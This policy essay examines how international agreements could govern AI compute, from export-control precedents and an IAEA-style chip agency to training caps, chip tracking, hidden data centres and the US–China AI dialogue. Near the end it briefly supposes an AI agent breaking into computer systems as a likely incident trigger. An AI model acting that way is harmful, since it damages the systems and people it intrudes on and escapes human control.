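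CoCom's rules kept members from undercutting one another. If an American company gave up a sale to Moscow, the rules barred a French company from making it instead. But CoCom depended on national officials to catch violations. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. Congress later barred the firms responsible from the American market for three years.

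CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. It now has 42 members, not including China or Taiwan. The members agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each decides for itself which exports to license.

Under the consensus rule of CoCom, the West's Cold War export control body, any member could block a sale, whereas the same rule in its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets any member block a new control. Russia has blocked most proposed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The other members can't simply expel it, because the arrangement has no procedure for that.

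Governments have worked around Russia in smaller groups. In 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain, Canada and others adopted nearly identical national controls on quantum computers and some chip technology. BIS encouraged this in September 2024 by dropping licence requirements for exports of many of these items to countries with equivalent controls. More recently, ten countries in the US-led Pax Silica group signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Japan and South Korea signed it, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, the governments with the most direct authority over ASML and TSMC, did not.

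A suppliers' group that included those two could cut almost any country off from new advanced chips. But the group would offer that country nothing in return for cooperating, and excluded countries can form groups of their own. Asia Times (2026) reports that China agreed to AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Inspection in return for access

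In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a bargain that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries with uranium would give some of it to the agency, which would supply it for peaceful projects and make sure nobody turned it into weapons. The agency opened in 1957. It never became a major supplier, because countries with reactors bought their fuel directly from exporters, but its inspections became a condition of most of those purchases.

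A chip agency could work the same way. A Malaysian data centre would register its chips, report its largest jobs and admit inspectors. In return, supplier states would promise to license its orders within a fixed time. Malaysia would gain a predictable supply, which it lacks under the American rules of November 2026, and the United States would get better information than a chip seller's questionnaire can provide.

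The IAEA keeps a reserve of uranium for buyers whose supply breaks down for political reasons. Since 2019 it has stored enough low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to fuel one large reactor, and any member that meets the safeguards conditions can apply to buy some. Stockpiling chips would work less well because, unlike uranium, they lose their value in a few years. A chip agency would do better to reserve time in working data centres and sell it to members that lose their supplier.

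A chip agreement would need to cover Taiwan, because an agency that couldn't enter TSMC's factories there would be nearly useless. Taiwan isn't a UN member and couldn't join most treaties, but there is a precedent for inspections there. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades under an agreement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan lost its seat in the agency. Negotiators could copy that arrangement if Beijing tolerated it again.

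A chip agency that counted only the chips in registered buildings would miss those in unregistered ones. Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty in Iraq. They had regularly visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been working on enriching uranium at undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information, but only in states that accept it.

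The biggest difference between the IAEA and a chip agency is who would have to accept inspection. The IAEA mainly checks states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. A chip agency that exempted the United States and China in this way would miss most of the world's compute, because together they have 82–90% of it by Epoch AI's two estimates.

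Arms control offers a better precedent for inspecting rivals. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Those inspectors only had to check what left the factory, but inspectors monitoring AI would need to know what was happening inside the building.

Punishing violations would also be harder. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. A chip agency could ask suppliers to stop deliveries to a country that cheats. This would hurt Malaysia badly and China somewhat, but would barely affect the United States.

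### Caps on training runs and clusters

Several groups have drafted agreements that would limit AI development by limiting compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set thresholds:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues
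- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues
- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre

All four date from 2025 and come from researchers and campaigners worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The table shows limits on a cluster's speed in H100s, counting each H100 as 10^15 operations per second.

| Draft | Training runs banned above | Runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters |
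|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licensed above about 100 H100s, banned above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licensed above about 1,000 H100s, banned above about 100,000 |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The two stricter drafts would therefore ban training runs of that size, while the other two would allow runs about 50 times as large.

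The 1,000 H200s in the Johor example perform roughly 10^18 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed they would take this long to reach each ban:

10^24 ÷ 10^18 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

10^27 ÷ 10^18 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years

A single mid-sized data centre could exceed the cap in the strictest draft in less than two weeks. Under Miotti's draft, the same centre would need a licence but could hardly exceed the cap within its hardware's lifetime. The choice of threshold therefore determines how many data centres inspectors must watch.

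Such a treaty would benefit the United States and China by letting each know that the other was not racing ahead. Neither country needs the treaty to get chips or fears being shut out, so it would be worth little to them if they couldn't check each other's compliance.

### Shared compute and the United Nations

The other three designs restrict compute, but many developing countries are more concerned that they have hardly any compute at all. The UN's AI advisory body has proposed "federated access", in which data centres stay with their owners but serve users from many countries. European governments already do something similar by buying supercomputers together through a joint body called EuroHPC. Researchers in participating countries apply for time on them.

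In its final report of September 2024, the advisory body also proposed a global fund that would accept money or computing time. Later that month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which calls for partnerships to increase access to resources including compute. The Compact isn't binding, and it left the fund as an option for the secretary-general to study.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion. If a chip cost $50,000 including its share of the building and network, the whole sum would buy 60,000 chips:

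60,000 ÷ 17,100,000 ≈ 0.35% of the world's AI compute

That would greatly help universities that now have none, but it wouldn't change who controls the supply. The summit itself produced a voluntary charter on wider access to AI resources, but it allocates no chips.

The Global Digital Compact also led the General Assembly to set up, in August 2025, a UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. Under its terms, each session ends with a summary by the co-chairs, so the Geneva meeting had no power to give any state a right to computing power.

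A fund would also need a promise from the United States, and perhaps from other supplier governments, to allow chip exports. Without one, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could refuse a licence if the fund wanted to put 60,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia for use by several countries. So far the UN texts have asked for money and partnerships, which are much easier to promise.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

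Any agreement that limits compute must verify how many chips factories make, where those chips go and what they run. A shared pool of compute needs similar checks if its donors want to prevent military use.

The most common measures in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are a register of where chips are and on-site inspectors, each included in seven. Six proposals include surprise inspections, and six would track chips from production onwards. Only three mention export controls on AI chips, which suggests that most of the drafters see an agreement as something different from the current American system.

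Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Without such a rule, a company in a country that had not signed could rent chips in one that had, much as a Chinese customer now rents them in Johor, Malaysia. Checks on the host country's data centres might catch a forbidden training run, but the agreement could not be enforced directly against the customer.

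Production is the easiest part to check because so few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to an approved data centre, and stopping production at any factory that won't cooperate. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. But inspectors would also have to enter China's factories. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips provide about a third of China's compute, and a register based on TSMC's output would miss nearly all of them.

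It is much harder to check what a chip runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of bookkeeping. A data centre keeps a log of its jobs and then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden training run. In a 30-day month, the 1,000 chips in Johor have 720,000 chip-hours. At peak speed, a run of 10^24 operations needs about 278,000 of them:

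10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 278,000 chip-hours

The owner would have to account for the other 442,000 hours, or 61% of the month, to show that no such run was possible. In practice it would have to account for more, because a cheating owner could spread the run over several months or data centres.

Inspectors can test the log by rerunning some of the jobs and comparing the results. The operator won't want to send its customers' code and data to a foreign government, so both governments would need to trust the data centre that does the tests. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry answers to users' questions, but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a big model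 together.

An agreement might also require tests of the finished models. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses, without learning how to copy it. Some chips already have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, though Scher and Thiergart doubt it could withstand an attack by a determined state.

They conclude that most of these technical methods need years of research, but that governments could replace many of them with physical access. An inspector who can walk through the building, count the chips and leave cameras behind has less need for sophisticated hardware, so the timing depends more on politics than on engineering.

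### A location check in Johor

A chip can help to show where it is. Suppose an inspector's server in Singapore sends a random number to one of the H200s in Johor. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds limits the distance to:

10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

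The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The quick reply therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China. Even if part of the route used radio, which is about 50% faster, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away.

A quick reply to a server in Singapore doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because a chip in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, could also reply within the time limit. A server closer to the data centre and a shorter time limit would narrow the area. A slow reply proves very little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can delay a signal even from a nearby chip.

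The check also depends on the key staying secret. As Scher and Thiergart point out, someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A cheap computer in Johor could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip, so all 1,000 chips in the Johor example would pass while the Chinese customer used them.

The United States may soon require something of this kind for exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the Commerce Department waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness. Eastland reports that in early December the bill was still waiting for Congress to pass the annual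 defence bill.

The Commerce Department could satisfy the March version of the Chip Security Act with inspections alone. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts "periodic on-site audits" as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is fair, and the department could address it by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

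Nvidia may not have shared the chip industry's public doubts about tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him they could track chips. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's later actions support his account.

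Nvidia now requires smaller foreign cloud companies to use location software called Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates where the chips are using data from them and the delay of network signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to enrol to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips.

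TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's monitoring software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites. That is about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had delivered by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not announced any penalties for customers that refuse. According to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Nvidia said at launch that it could not use the software to switch chips off.

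The tool would be less useful in the Johor example than in a data centre with newer chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the tool works with three generations of chips but can cryptographically verify that the hardware is genuine for only the latest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200 belongs to the oldest of the three.

An American company's software would also be a poor basis for a treaty with China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for chips to be tracked. China would want to inspect any tracking device or help design it. The United States would presumably want the same if Huawei offered to monitor Chinese chips.

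### Cheaper training and hidden chips

A fixed cap on training compute would restrict less each year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated for language models, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched with about 10^24 in two years. To keep such models under control, the parties to an agreement would have to lower the cap and monitor much smaller data centres.

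Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data centre inspectors could find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. In one test, satellite images revealed every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the Johor example, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

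Including smaller data centres also increases the number of places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt detection limit rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

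Defenders of caps can answer that inspectors don't have to search for chips they have tracked since the factory. Searches get harder as AI systems need less compute, but this barely affects a register of new chips. The register also becomes more complete as older, unregistered chips wear out or become obsolete. On this view, a cap mainly gains time, and an agreement needs a regular procedure for revising the cap.

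The register does not cover chips that factories have already shipped. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Buyers of smuggled chips have a strong reason not to declare them.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 12 days, and 100,000 would reach 10^27, the highest threshold for a ban in any of the four drafts, in under four months. An agreement could offer some protection against small-scale cheating in its early years, but it could not guarantee that no one was secretly training a frontier model.

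Whistleblowers may reveal hidden chips that satellites can't find. Five of the eight proposals protect whistleblowers, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would pay them. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, someone who reports chip smuggling could receive 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a fine as large as Seagate's $300 million, the reward would be $30–90 million. The House still had to vote on the bill. A large secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them could become rich by reporting it, but the reward is less tempting to someone whose family lives under the government hiding the chips.

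### Whether an agreement would freeze the present order

Importing countries object that an agreement written by the states that have chips could make those states' advantage permanent, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for five nuclear powers. All five promised to negotiate about disarmament when they joined the treaty, and they still have their nuclear weapons.

The risk that an agreement would disadvantage countries that are behind depends on its design. A suppliers' arrangement is openly unequal because its members decide what everyone else may buy. National quotas based on what each country owns today would be just as bad for latecomers. A cap on the size of any single training run would restrict the United States more than Malaysia, since only a handful of companies can afford runs near the limit. But it would still leave American companies with most of the world's chips for running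 finished models.

Negotiators could reduce the inequality by giving importers votes in the agency, a right to appeal against refusals and a guaranteed minimum supply. They could also tie inspections to deliveries, so that a country admits inspectors as its chips arrive and may send them home if deliveries stop. The NPT has no comparable link between inspections and disarmament. Supplier states would dislike such terms, but they would gain a host government that wants the inspections to work, which they can't easily obtain by threats.

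### The US–China dialogue

All of this assumes that the United States and China want an agreement, and at present they want something much smaller. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". Neither excerpt mentions chips, caps or inspections.

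On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and said the technology must stay under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

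Trump has ruled out most of what a chip treaty would need. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). The next day he said that the two countries could work on safeguards together but that American chip limits would stay. He added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). That belief gives him little reason to accept a cap while the United States is ahead.

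He also said he would not let American companies build data centres overseas. Taken literally, that would end the Gulf projects his administration has promoted and remove the main thing the United States could offer importers in return for inspections.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. A bad enough accident could change that. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

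The incident channel could still give governments the staff and contacts they would need to declare their chips under an agreement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, told VOA that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country as a likely trigger. A government that collects such reports will have staff who know which companies run the largest systems and whom to call there.
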